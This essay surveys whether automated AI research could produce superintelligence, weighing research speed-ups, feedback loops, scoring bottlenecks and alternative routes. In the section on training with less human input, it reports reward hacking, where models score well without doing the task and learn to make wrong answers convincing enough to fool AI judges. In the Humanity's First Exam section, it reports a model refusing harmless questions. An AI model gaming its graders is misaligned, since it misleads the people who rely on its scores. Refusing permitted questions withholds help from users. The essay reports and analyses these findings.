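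Fable 5 is also the model that made people 1.8 times as fast in METR's experiment. It was very helpful to someone improving an existing script, but nearly useless at finding a new method alone. The tasks themselves were also different, so we can't attribute the whole difference to human guidance. Still, a model can clearly speed up a researcher's work a lot without being able to replace the researcher.

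Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering. Those researchers then judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to give a failure rate, and the study dates from July, which is old at the current pace of progress. But the agents' failures match what Epoch AI found. The models could build and run experiments but could not reliably tell whether their results were any good.

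The contrast between these failures and the *TasteVal* results suggests that different parts of research taste develop at different speeds. Opus 5.5 is good at choosing the next experiment when somebody has framed the question, but it seems worse at thinking of new methods and judging honestly whether they work. A Superhuman AI Researcher would need all of these abilities, but a company can gain a lot of speed from the first alone.

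### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

So far, people have remained part of AI research, and hiring limits how fast their number can grow. If AI did all the research, better AI would mean more and better researchers, and so still better AI, a loop called recursive self-improvement. The loop can speed up, but it can also slow down, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

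Davidson divides the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour. More labour produces more research effort in total, though experiments may hold it back. More effort then produces better AI. We can describe each stage with one number:

- *a* is how many times research labour doubles when software efficiency doubles once.
- *b* is how many times total research effort doubles when labour doubles once and the supply of chips stays the same.
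- *r* is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

The loop speeds up if a × b × r is greater than 1, and fades if it is less than 1.

In the simplest case, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *a* is 1. If chips were no constraint, *b* would also be 1, and whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend on *r*. If each doubling of research effort brings more than one doubling of efficiency, efficiency doubles faster each time, but if it brings less than one, progress continues with each doubling taking longer than the last.

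Experiments make this condition harder to meet. With Greenblatt's exponent, *b* is only 0.55, so *r* would have to exceed 1.8. But better AI is also cleverer, so *a* can be greater than 1. The following examples use invented values of *a* and *r*, and assume the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| *a* | *b* | *r* | a × b × r | Fifth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 13 months |
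| 1 | 0.55 | 2 | 1.1 | 5.2 months |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 2.9 months |

Fairly small differences in these numbers determine whether the process would become very slow or go through many doublings in a couple of years.

Davidson thinks METR's findings are most informative about the first stage. A moderate rise in AI capability came with a large rise in useful research labour, so *a* looks higher than he had believed. The findings also count against the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, held by some economists, that faster researchers achieve almost nothing unless compute speeds up too. A doubling of the pace is hard to reconcile with such a strict limit if Davidson is right that compute growth did not accelerate. But this evidence is much weaker if Tadepalli is right that experimental compute did.

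METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Davidson has always considered later bottlenecks more plausible than immediate ones, because a company can cut wasteful experiments and run ones that need less compute before the shortage of chips becomes severe. Greenblatt likewise trusts his formula only for inputs up to about 30 times their starting level.

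*r* is the hardest value to estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of software progress rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change the estimates by almost a factor of ten. Much of the progress may also have come from better training data, which more thinking can't always produce.

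A further difficulty is that some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses hypothetical numbers to describe a network design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Someone who compared the two designs at the larger size would credit the researchers with a fourfold gain, although most of it appeared only because the company had bought more chips. Past progress would then overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

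Davidson expects this error to be small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the size of their training runs doesn't change much in that time. He asks the companies to publish data that would show whether he is right. Overall, he is unsure whether the loop would speed up. Even if it didn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, because having so many more researchers would still bring a one-off gain.

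### Is AI research more like mathematics or like making chips?

Patel bases his case for rapid self-improvement on the resemblance between AI research and mathematics, where results are also easy to check. Some kinds of AI research resemble mathematics more than others. Making a script run faster, as in METR's experiment, has nearly everything that makes mathematics suitable for AI, since the result is a number and an attempt costs little. New training methods are also judged by a number, but Epoch AI's models did badly at inventing them, perhaps partly because each attempt costs more. A model working on a proof can try hundreds of ideas for the cost of the tokens, and a computer can check a formal proof with little computation. Testing a new training method requires a training run, and the most important methods may need a large one. The result of a small run can also be misleading if the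 method only works at scale, whereas a correct proof of a small lemma stays correct as part of a bigger proof.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and author, has long argued that self-improvement meets diminishing returns. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), he argued that the difficulty of designing a more intelligent system may grow faster than the designers' intelligence. He pointed to chip companies, where thousands of engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and progress has been steady rather than explosive.

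The history of chips shows diminishing returns. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But that is only about four doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty times in the same period. This puts *r*, as defined above, at around 5, which is very high. Faster computers did not replace the engineers, so chip progress did not run away. The loop lacked its first stage, from better products to more research labour, which is where METR's findings are most striking. Naam's example therefore shows that returns can diminish for decades without stopping progress, but it doesn't show whether a loop without people in it would fade.

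Patel's forecast requires automated researchers to make six years' worth of progress in one year, after which the loop could fade. But six times the usual pace is far beyond anything METR measured. In Greenblatt's model, if experimental compute stays on its old trend, that pace would require a labour uplift of about 49, well outside the range in which he trusts the formula. That pace is also at least twice the one-off gain that Davidson expects from full automation. To get from two or three times the usual pace to six, a company would need either many more chips for experiments or a loop that speeds up.

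## Would skill at checkable tasks become superhuman ability in every field?

AI research suits AI partly because so much of it produces numerical results. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would also have to equal the best managers, lawyers and historians, whose work rarely does. Tadepalli considers the step from AI research to these other fields the main point of disagreement about superintelligence. He adds that METR's findings at Anthropic are no evidence about this step, because they concern only progress towards automating AI research.

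### The bottleneck argument

A model can practise a task through RL only if something scores its attempts, and for fuzzy tasks nobody can score the result quickly, cheaply and reliably. The argument that this will hold AI back runs as follows:

1. A model becomes expert at a task mainly by practising it, and its skill carries over only partly to other tasks.
2. In most fields, every available score is slow, costly or easy to corrupt.
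3. Records of experts at work can't replace practice, because few exist for most kinds of work. The missing information lies in how customers, patients and rivals behave, and a laboratory can't calculate it.
4. Automated AI research will therefore not, by itself, quickly produce experts in these fields.

The four main replies are that skills might carry over better than the first claim implies, AI judges might supply good scores, better learning algorithms might need much less practice, and companies might gather the missing experience by deploying AI widely.

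### What it would take to score a manager

Suppose a developer wants to use RL to train a model to run a company that makes bicycle lights. When the task was to fix a date function, the model could make 16 attempts from the same starting point within minutes. A single attempt at running the company would involve at least a year of decisions about prices, staff and designs, and the natural score would be profit. The developer would need many similar companies whose owners were willing to let a half-trained model run them.

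Profit also depends on luck. Suppose one way of running the company earns 5% more than another on average, but luck typically moves a year's profit up or down by 20%. A common rule of thumb in statistics gives the number of companies needed to detect the difference fairly reliably:

companies for each method = 16 × (20 ÷ 5)² = 256

That is enough for one comparison, but RL makes thousands of small adjustments. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, so a run of the same length would take 10,400 years if the scores for each step took a year to arrive.

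The developer could use a faster score, but every option has a weakness. If the score is monthly profit, a model can raise it by cutting maintenance and product research, and the damage may not appear for years. Experienced executives could grade the model's plans, but their time is expensive, and the model might learn to write plans they like, whether or not the plans would work. A simulated market would give results in seconds, but those results would depend on the programmer's assumptions about what customers want.

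Human managers don't need 256 companies to learn from. A good one may have worked at three or four, and relies on what she has read, what colleagues have told her and a general understanding of people. So the calculation is a strong reason to doubt that today's RL could train a manager directly, but a much weaker reason to think that AI can't learn management. To be a TED-AI, a system only has to match the best people, who don't have a set of correct answers to learn from either.

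### Practice that only the world can supply

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at its benchmarks and appear to be approaching superintelligence, without a matching improvement in its abilities in the outside world.

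He thinks coding is a misleading example because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. He compares learning from such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching AI to code would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. In his view, most fields are in that position now.

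Reed argues that a more efficient learner would not solve this, because even a learner that needs a thousandth of the data cannot learn from none. He doesn't think simulation would solve it either, because some information comes into existence only when people make choices in a market, an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Cyclists may not know whether they would pay extra for a light with a built-in alarm until they see one in a shop, so even an extremely intelligent simulator could not look up the answer beforehand.

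Scores can also be misleading in fields with plenty of data. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If grading misses that many flaws in programming, a test of how well a model would run a company is likely to miss more.

Reed's claim that the data do not exist goes too far for many jobs. Companies keep emails, accounts, meeting notes and customer complaints, which record much of how managers work, and an AI company could buy access to them. His point about markets is stronger, but it also applies to people, since no manager knows how cyclists will react to a new light before it goes on sale. This ignorance limits how far an AI without experience of its own could surpass the best managers, but it doesn't prevent the AI from matching them.

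Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but he expects it to come from a slow and expensive process of deploying AI across the economy and collecting data from the results. If he is right, the last step still happens, but it takes years longer than Patel or the AI Futures Project expects.

### Who chooses the problem?

Mathematics has a nearly perfect check for proofs, but mathematicians do more than prove things. Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* describes a long series of automations. Calculators and computers took over numerical work, which had filled about half the working lives of some eminent mathematicians. Software then took over much of the rearranging of formulas, and AI is now taking over proof. That leaves choosing good questions and opening new fields, which Ord considers deeper work.

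A system can't find good questions by trying every possible one. Ord points out that there are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still never reach the unit-distance problem by going through them one by one. Mathematicians somehow find the interesting questions without producing most of the dull ones. This skill has no good benchmark, so there is no checkable reward to train it with.

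Starting a new field is even harder to score. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians began to study curved spaces and spaces with more than three dimensions. Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years. A developer who wanted to reward a model for starting a field like this might have to wait decades to see whether other people's work in it was fruitful. Counting citations would be quicker, but a model could get cited by choosing fashionable topics.

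According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao also treats finding and verifying a proof as only one stage of problem solving, and the one at which AI is already pretty good.

Ord says there is little evidence either way about whether AI can ask good questions, and that it may learn to very soon. Pretraining could help, since research papers record which questions mathematicians thought worth asking. But a system that could prove any theorem it was given and never asked an interesting question would not be a TED-AI, because the best mathematicians also ask interesting questions.

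Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, makes a similar distinction within AI research. He agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering for large groups of chips within a few years, because training speed and cost per answer are easy to measure. He even thinks AI could automate much of pretraining research within two or three years, at least the choice of data and network designs for today's kinds of models. But he expects this to produce similar models that are cheaper and more efficient, and that may lack economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

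His forecast for biology and chemistry is in between. Models are already superhuman at searching the literature, he writes, so they should find many connections between small groups of scientists who rarely talk to each other. He is unsure whether that would begin a new era of discovery or just speed up existing scientific progress.

Lambert's doubts start at an earlier step than Reed's. An AI that does all the engineering but has no good new ideas is not a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a company would still want its best people. Someone who expects AI to acquire research taste as well has less reason to accept Lambert's conclusion, but would still have to answer Reed's doubts.

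### How far does skill carry over?

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, directly measured how much training on checkable tasks helps with fuzzy ones. They trained copies of a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model in different ways, using 5,000 prompts each time. One copy practised competition mathematics, with an automatic check. Another practised open-ended conversation, scored by a reward model trained on human preferences. The conversation columns below give the percentage of comparisons each copy won against a reference model, as decided by an AI judge.

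| RL training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half of each, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

Training on mathematics alone transferred substantially to conversation, producing 45% of the improvement that conversation training achieved on one test and 71% on the other. Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two conversation tests, almost the same as the model trained on a few thousand mathematics problems.

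Skill also carried over in the other direction. The copy trained on conversation was given no correct answers, yet it improved at mathematics almost as much as the copy trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already detect some correct reasoning.

These results suggest that the first claim of the bottleneck argument is about half right, at least for small models. But conversation is an easy fuzzy task, since a reader can tell within a minute which of two answers is better. Part of the transfer may also come from the model learning to answer people at all, which pretrained models often do badly, and neither of these things would help much with running a company.

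Other evidence is mixed too. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from several Chinese universities, cites experiments in which RL on mathematics preserved or improved other abilities more reliably than training on worked examples did. It also cites work in which reasoning learned from checkable tasks helped much less with general questions. Patel is encouraged that reasoning models, which developers first built for school mathematics and simple programs, are now useful in many fields. But developers have since trained these models on many other tasks, so their usefulness can't all be due to transfer.

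### Can AI supply the scores and the practice?

Developers already use AI models to judge fuzzy tasks, and these judges work best with a rubric, a list of specific criteria. For a plan to launch a new bicycle light, the criteria might include a reason for the expected sales and a response if a rival cuts its price. A program could check the budget's arithmetic, and the AI judge could assess the rest. Yang and colleagues describe a medical model that practised on simulated patients, while a second model wrote criteria for each case and graded the conversation.

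The judge is limited by the source of its standards. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which tries to train a reward model to recognise expert writing, warns that non-experts' preferences can't certify expert quality, let alone superhuman quality. Raters can judge work somewhat better than they could produce, as an editor does when she recognises a better novel than she could write. But when two plans are both too good for the judge to assess properly, its scores depend on something other than their quality.

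Yang and colleagues rank the alternatives in five levels by how much people still have to contribute while the model trains. The last column applies each level to the bicycle-light company.

| Level | Where scores and tasks come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0: human supervision of each task | People supply an answer, test or judgement for every task | Executives grade every plan |
| L1: human-grounded evaluation | People's standards go into a reusable judge, reward model or rubric | An AI judge applies the executives' rubric to thousands of plans |
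| L2: reward beyond human evaluation | Scores come from results, stored references or the model's own confidence | The score is the company's profit, real or simulated |
| L3: experience beyond human design | The system also finds or creates its own tasks and surroundings | AI invents companies and markets to practise on |
| L4: autonomous co-evolution | Model, scores and tasks keep changing together, while people set goals and limits and carry out audits | As the model improves, AI creates tougher rivals and better tests of management |

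The ladder measures how much people are involved in training, so a higher level does not necessarily mean a more capable system. A mathematics problem with a human-written answer is still at L0, even though a program marks the responses, because a person must write another answer for each new problem. L4 is an ideal. Yang and colleagues write that no existing system runs the entire loop without people, who still provide fixed software, game rules or goals.

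Four things can go wrong as people become less involved in training. The first is reward hacking, in which the model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Some AI judges have given high marks to answers that consisted only of punctuation or a stock opening phrase. A model trained on such a judge's scores could learn to fill its business plans with phrases that raise its score.

Feedback drift occurs when the scores move away from what people wanted. In one system, a checker learned only from its own majority votes, and its errors built up until it marked every answer as correct. The developers limited this by comparing the checker with fixed rules on questions with known answers. In another experiment, a model trained against an AI judge made its wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate. These answers could also fool judges from other model families.

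A system that writes its own tasks can also suffer curriculum collapse, where the tasks become trivial, impossible or repetitive. One remedy is to reward the task writer according to how often the model succeeds:

reward = success rate × (1 − success rate)

This is highest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. It keeps the problems at about the right difficulty but doesn't encourage variety, so the system could keep writing equally difficult problems about a single topic, such as bicycle prices.

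Finally, environment errors make the simulation differ from the real world. If simulated customers never return faulty lights, the model may learn to save money on quality control. That would work well in the simulation but fail once real customers started returning the lights.

Yang and colleagues recommend checking these systems against evidence from outside the training loop, such as fixed tests, an unrelated judge and occasional expert audits. They report that these self-trained systems have so far improved at first and then levelled off below systems trained with correct answers, which supports the bottleneck argument. But developers may not need outside evidence for every attempt. A developer could score a million plans with an AI judge and use the results of a few hundred real companies to find where the judge is wrong.

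### How uneven are today's models?

Ability does not spread evenly from mathematics to everything else, since a model that proves new theorems can still miscount coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote each question in four versions and kept a set of four only if at least three of four people had solved the original version. They measured how often a model got a single answer right and how often it would get all 16 right if it answered each version four times.

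| Model | Single answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts in the *TasteVal* study, yet it would answer fewer than two-thirds of these simple questions correctly in all 16 attempts. About four percentage points of its shortfall came from refusing to answer harmless questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors in visual perception, most often misjudged positions or miscounted objects. Another 8% came from answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, such as giving the textbook solution to a riddle after someone had changed its key detail.

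Longer reasoning helped mainly with text, since a model that has misread a picture can't correct the mistake by thinking longer. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its rate of getting all 16 right fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only three points on visual ones.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in a harder test of 21 visual abilities. Eight models each tried every item three times, and all their attempts failed on 62% of the counting items, compared with 16% of items overall. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but trailed a generally weaker model at recognising colours.

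*Humanity's First Exam* does not show that people are more reliable than the models. Individual people, working without calculators or other tools, got 91% of the original questions right, slightly below every model in the table. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test this. They also chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the exam exaggerates how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

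People and models fail at different things, however. The models tended to do worst on the subjects people found easiest, and they almost always got logical deduction right, where people did worst. This supports the claim that skill doesn't spread evenly, but it is little evidence for a fuzzy-task bottleneck, because counting mugs has a definite answer that developers can use as a score. The weakness is also shrinking quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 right for 50% of the questions, and its successor did so for 74%.

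### Would automated researchers get round the bottleneck?

Patel's main reply is that better learning methods would help in every field. One test he proposes is whether a system trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argues that researchers can improve the training data for a field without being experts in it. He thinks most gains in pretraining data have come from better filtering and better synthetic text, which is ordinary machine-learning work.

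That evidence concerns fields people have already written a lot about. It doesn't show that a machine-learning researcher could produce good practice material for running a company. Still, present methods could improve considerably. Lambert reports that much of the practice material companies buy for RL is of remarkably low quality, that leading laboratories benefit from it anyway, and that many of its faults are clearly fixable.

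A system that learned from experience as efficiently as a person would greatly weaken the bottleneck argument, because it could learn to manage as people do, from a few cases and a lot of general knowledge. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop such a system in isolation. They would need a wide range of real problems to find out which of two learning algorithms is better. But an AI company has customers, staff, suppliers and budgets, so its own operations could provide many of those problems. New games and old scientific data could provide others.

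Deployment would add far more. If 10,000 small companies let copies of a model manage them and shared the results, the developer could compare 39 strategies a year, with 256 companies using each. No human manager could learn from so many cases. Differences between the companies would complicate the comparisons, and a clever pricing strategy might stop working once thousands of companies had adopted it. Many owners would also refuse to share their records. Reed thinks AI companies might respond by taking over whole industries themselves, one at a time.

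AI would then probably reach expert level first in fields where results come back quickly, such as advertising or customer support, and last in fields where they take years, such as company strategy or education. The AI Futures Project's definition of a TED-AI allows three months of preparation. In that time, a system could practise the faster kind of work on a very large scale, but it couldn't see how a five-year strategy turns out, so for the slower kind it would have to rely on judgement it had developed elsewhere.

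## Which other developments could replace, redirect or halt the route?

Some researchers conclude that today's training method lacks something people have, because a good manager learns from three or four companies and nineteenth-century mathematicians opened new fields with nobody to score their work. These researchers have raised billions of dollars to build alternatives. If an alternative succeeds, AI could become superhuman by another route, or today's developers could add the new method to their own. Companies and governments could also decide to stop development.

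### Four pathways and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways for AI to progress from roughly human level to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling. A paradigm shift could replace today's networks or training methods. Many agents of human ability could form a collective far more capable than any one of them. Finally, AI could improve itself recursively.

These pathways can combine. Scaling makes agents cheap enough to run in large collectives, a collective can do AI research, and that research might produce a new paradigm that gets better performance from the same chips. AI can also improve recursively without redesigning itself, as AlphaZero did by training on games it played against itself. Similarly, a collective could divide its work more efficiently and use the savings to run more agents.

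Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress. The middle column matches each friction to the links in the chain from scaling to superhuman AI.

| Friction | Links it would weaken | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Good data run out | Pretraining and RL | Simulations and records of agents at work |
| Money, energy or materials run short | Growth in computing power | Income from AI and more efficient algorithms |
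| Today's kind of neural network is not enough | Learning from experience, breadth across fields | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | Automated AI research | Far more automated researchers |
| AI can't form new concepts (the "abstraction barrier") | Learning from experience, breadth across fields | Learning by acting in the world, or large collectives |
| Nobody can score superhuman work fast enough (the "evaluation problem") | RL, automated AI research, breadth across fields | Tests written by AI, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
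| People deliberately slow AI down | Depends on the measure | Competition between companies and between countries |

The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis proposed by Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors. Models trained on human writing are very good at recombining human concepts, but Lerchner doubts that they can form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reach general relativity, because it would lack calculus, the law of gravitation and electromagnetism. OpenAI's unit-distance proof doesn't show whether models can form new concepts, because it used ideas that mathematicians already had. If the barrier is real, AI would have to form concepts by observing and experimenting, which would limit progress to the speed of the experiments.

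### World models

A world model predicts how the world will change, usually in response to an action. The best-known advocate of world models is Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he considers large language models a dead end.

LeCun's design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Suppose a JEPA system is learning from a video in which somebody knocks a glass off a table. A program that generates video would have to predict every pixel, including the position of each splinter, which nobody could know in advance. JEPA uses one network, the encoder, to turn each image into a list of numbers that summarises it. Another network, the predictor, receives the summary of the earlier image along with the action, and predicts the summary of the later image. Training then reduces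 the error:

error = distance between the predicted summary and the actual summary

The summary can leave out the splinters and keep the fact that the glass broke. But an encoder that gave every image the same summary would reduce the prediction error to zero without learning anything, so developers have to add something that keeps the summaries different. Once trained, the system can plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the best one. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects it had never seen before.

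That is still far from general intelligence. The head of Odyssey, a world-model company, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They need a lot of video of ordinary activities, which is much harder to collect than text, so companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers published by his circle in May supported the idea behind JEPA but found that current models are brittle. TechCrunch's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that AMI Labs and its rivals publish little, so outsiders can't easily tell how much has changed since then.

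*The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a New York University newsletter, describes a world model that bears on continual learning because LeCun and three colleagues designed it to adapt after training ends. If an object weighs less than expected, for example, the model can adjust to the difference while it plans.

Language models may already contain world models of a sort. In 2022, researchers trained a small one on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and found that its internal activity represented the board. But in a later experiment, a model trained on driving directions for New York gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make detours, and its internal map contained impossible streets. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in an August 2026 article on the Chinese site Huxiu, thinks "world model" has become a label for everything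 that current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

LeCun is right that language models are weak at perceiving the physical world. Most of their wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from misreading pictures. But ordinary training is quickly reducing that weakness, and it matters little for AI research, which consists mostly of text, code and numbers. World models are therefore more likely to broaden the range of fields AI can work in than to help automate AI research.

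### Learning without human data

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, wants to build AI without any human data. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest first funding round in European history, and has hired three researchers who worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a post by the investor Sequoia Capital, describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything from its own experience, beginning with basic movement and ending with intellectual breakthroughs.

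Such an agent would start with no knowledge in a simulated world, try actions, and repeat those that led to reward, as AlphaZero did in chess. Silver's argument for this approach resembles Lerchner's. In an interview with Wired, Silver imagines sending a system trained on text back to a time when most people thought the Earth was flat. It would probably repeat their belief, because it has no way of testing reality for itself.

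Getting started is hard because random attempts at a difficult task almost never succeed. Even AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, because StarCraft was too complicated to learn from random play. Silver's agents would need a series of simulated worlds that lead from easy tasks to hard ones, which somebody would have to build. The agents couldn't learn anything the builders left out. Sutton, who supervised Silver's doctorate, thinks no simulator can be rich enough.

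Ineffable has no product, so the evidence for its approach still comes mainly from games. A result from another company, Induction Labs, supports a more modest version of the approach. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model trained on experience it had found for itself outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work. Existing developers could use the same idea to supply practice tasks for RL while keeping pretraining.

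Limits on computing power would also apply to this approach, because it would replace pretraining with much more RL. Ineffable plans to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors at Google's data centres, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

### Explicit rules and concepts

Until the 1980s, most AI was symbolic, meaning that people wrote its knowledge down as explicit rules. For example, doctors described how they recognised an infection, and programmers turned the description into hundreds of if-then statements. The programs were easy to understand but failed on anything the rules didn't cover. Neurosymbolic systems combine this kind of explicit reasoning with neural networks.

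Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Unreasonable Labs, thinks the combination is necessary for real invention. He told Transformer that a language model is like a net, which has holes however densely you weave it. He believes people keep a network of concepts that they can rearrange and extend, whereas a trained model's weights stay fixed.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) tested how far explicit reasoning can go alone. Their program, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It attempts ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs. AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the grids. An instruction such as "mirror the left half" takes far less space than a list of every square. AlexNot keeps the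 programs that compress the examples best, varies them and searches again.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When Case and Danger combined it with the previous year's best neural entry in a contest, the combination scored 31.53%, which they say is better than either alone. They do not recommend going back to purely symbolic AI. The low cost is impressive, but the puzzles suit this method unusually well, because each has a compact rule and all the information fits on a few small grids.

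There is less evidence that neurosymbolic systems can invent new concepts. Unreasonable Labs says its platform designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the problem. Scientists had also been publishing such designs for decades.

Neurosymbolic methods are more likely to improve the present route than to replace it, because the route already includes a good deal of explicit reasoning. Language models write and run programs, and some work with proof checkers, which are symbolic systems that accept or reject each step of a proof.

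### Brain-like AI

Byrnes doubts that a frozen model can imitate long-term learning and expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of system. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) describes this system as an "actor-critic model-based" RL agent. It has a world model that predicts the results of actions, a critic that estimates how good those results would be, and an actor that chooses what to do.

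For example, the engineer who joins a firm with an odd billing program might consider removing a rounding step. Her world model predicts that this would break the bank reports, her critic rates that outcome as bad, and she leaves the code alone. If the prediction is wrong, all three parts change, and she will act differently next time. A brain-like AI would keep learning this way for as long as it was in use.

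Byrnes proposes testing whether a system learns well enough by putting millions of copies in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and seeing whether they invent new sciences and technologies. Humanity passed a similar test, starting without language or writing and receiving no training data from outside. Byrnes thinks that language models as we know them would fail. Their context windows could not hold whole new sciences, and if they updated their weights with whatever ideas they judged correct, errors would build up. He argues that they would need a way to select ideas based on whether they work.

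One commenter asks whether competent adults who could remember only the past hour but took obsessive notes could still invent things in such a box. They probably could, though slowly, and some of their inventions would be better ways of keeping notes. Automated AI research is a much easier test than the sealed box, because the models start with everything people have written and experiments can show whether each idea works.

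This alternative is important because it might need very little compute. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) revives an older scenario in which a small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement" that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. The human brain shows that efficient learning is physically possible. It runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. The RL stage for Reflection AI's Beam used about 14,000 megawatt-hours, or about 4,000 times as much.

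That comparison doesn't show that computer chips could learn as efficiently, because evolution has already given the brain much of its structure and chips use more energy for each operation. Nobody has built a brain-like AI that works, so there is no trend to measure. Even with the right algorithm, progress might not be sudden. Chess and Go programs took decades to get from beginner level to beating the champions. Byrnes can reply that most of those years went into finding the right method, and that AlphaZero needed only hours of training once DeepMind had found it.

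### Large collectives of agents

A collective of AI agents might be able to do things that no single agent can, just as human organisations can do things that no single person can. Genewein and colleagues imagine fully automated companies whose agents specialise, and markets in which agents buy services from one another. Agents can exchange information much faster than people, so an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, and the company would need fewer layers of management.

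Small teams of AI agents already exist, such as the group of about 60 copies of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis. A much larger team would run into practical limits. If each of 10,000 agents wrote a daily report of 1,000 tokens, the AI chief executive would have 10 million tokens to read each day, ten times what a million-token context window can hold. Some of the agents would have to summarise the reports for it, which would bring back layers of management.

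Copies also tend to have the same weaknesses. A thousand copies of GPT-5 could finish easier tasks sooner, but they might still fail at tasks that require a skill GPT-5 lacks. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models can gain from working as a group.

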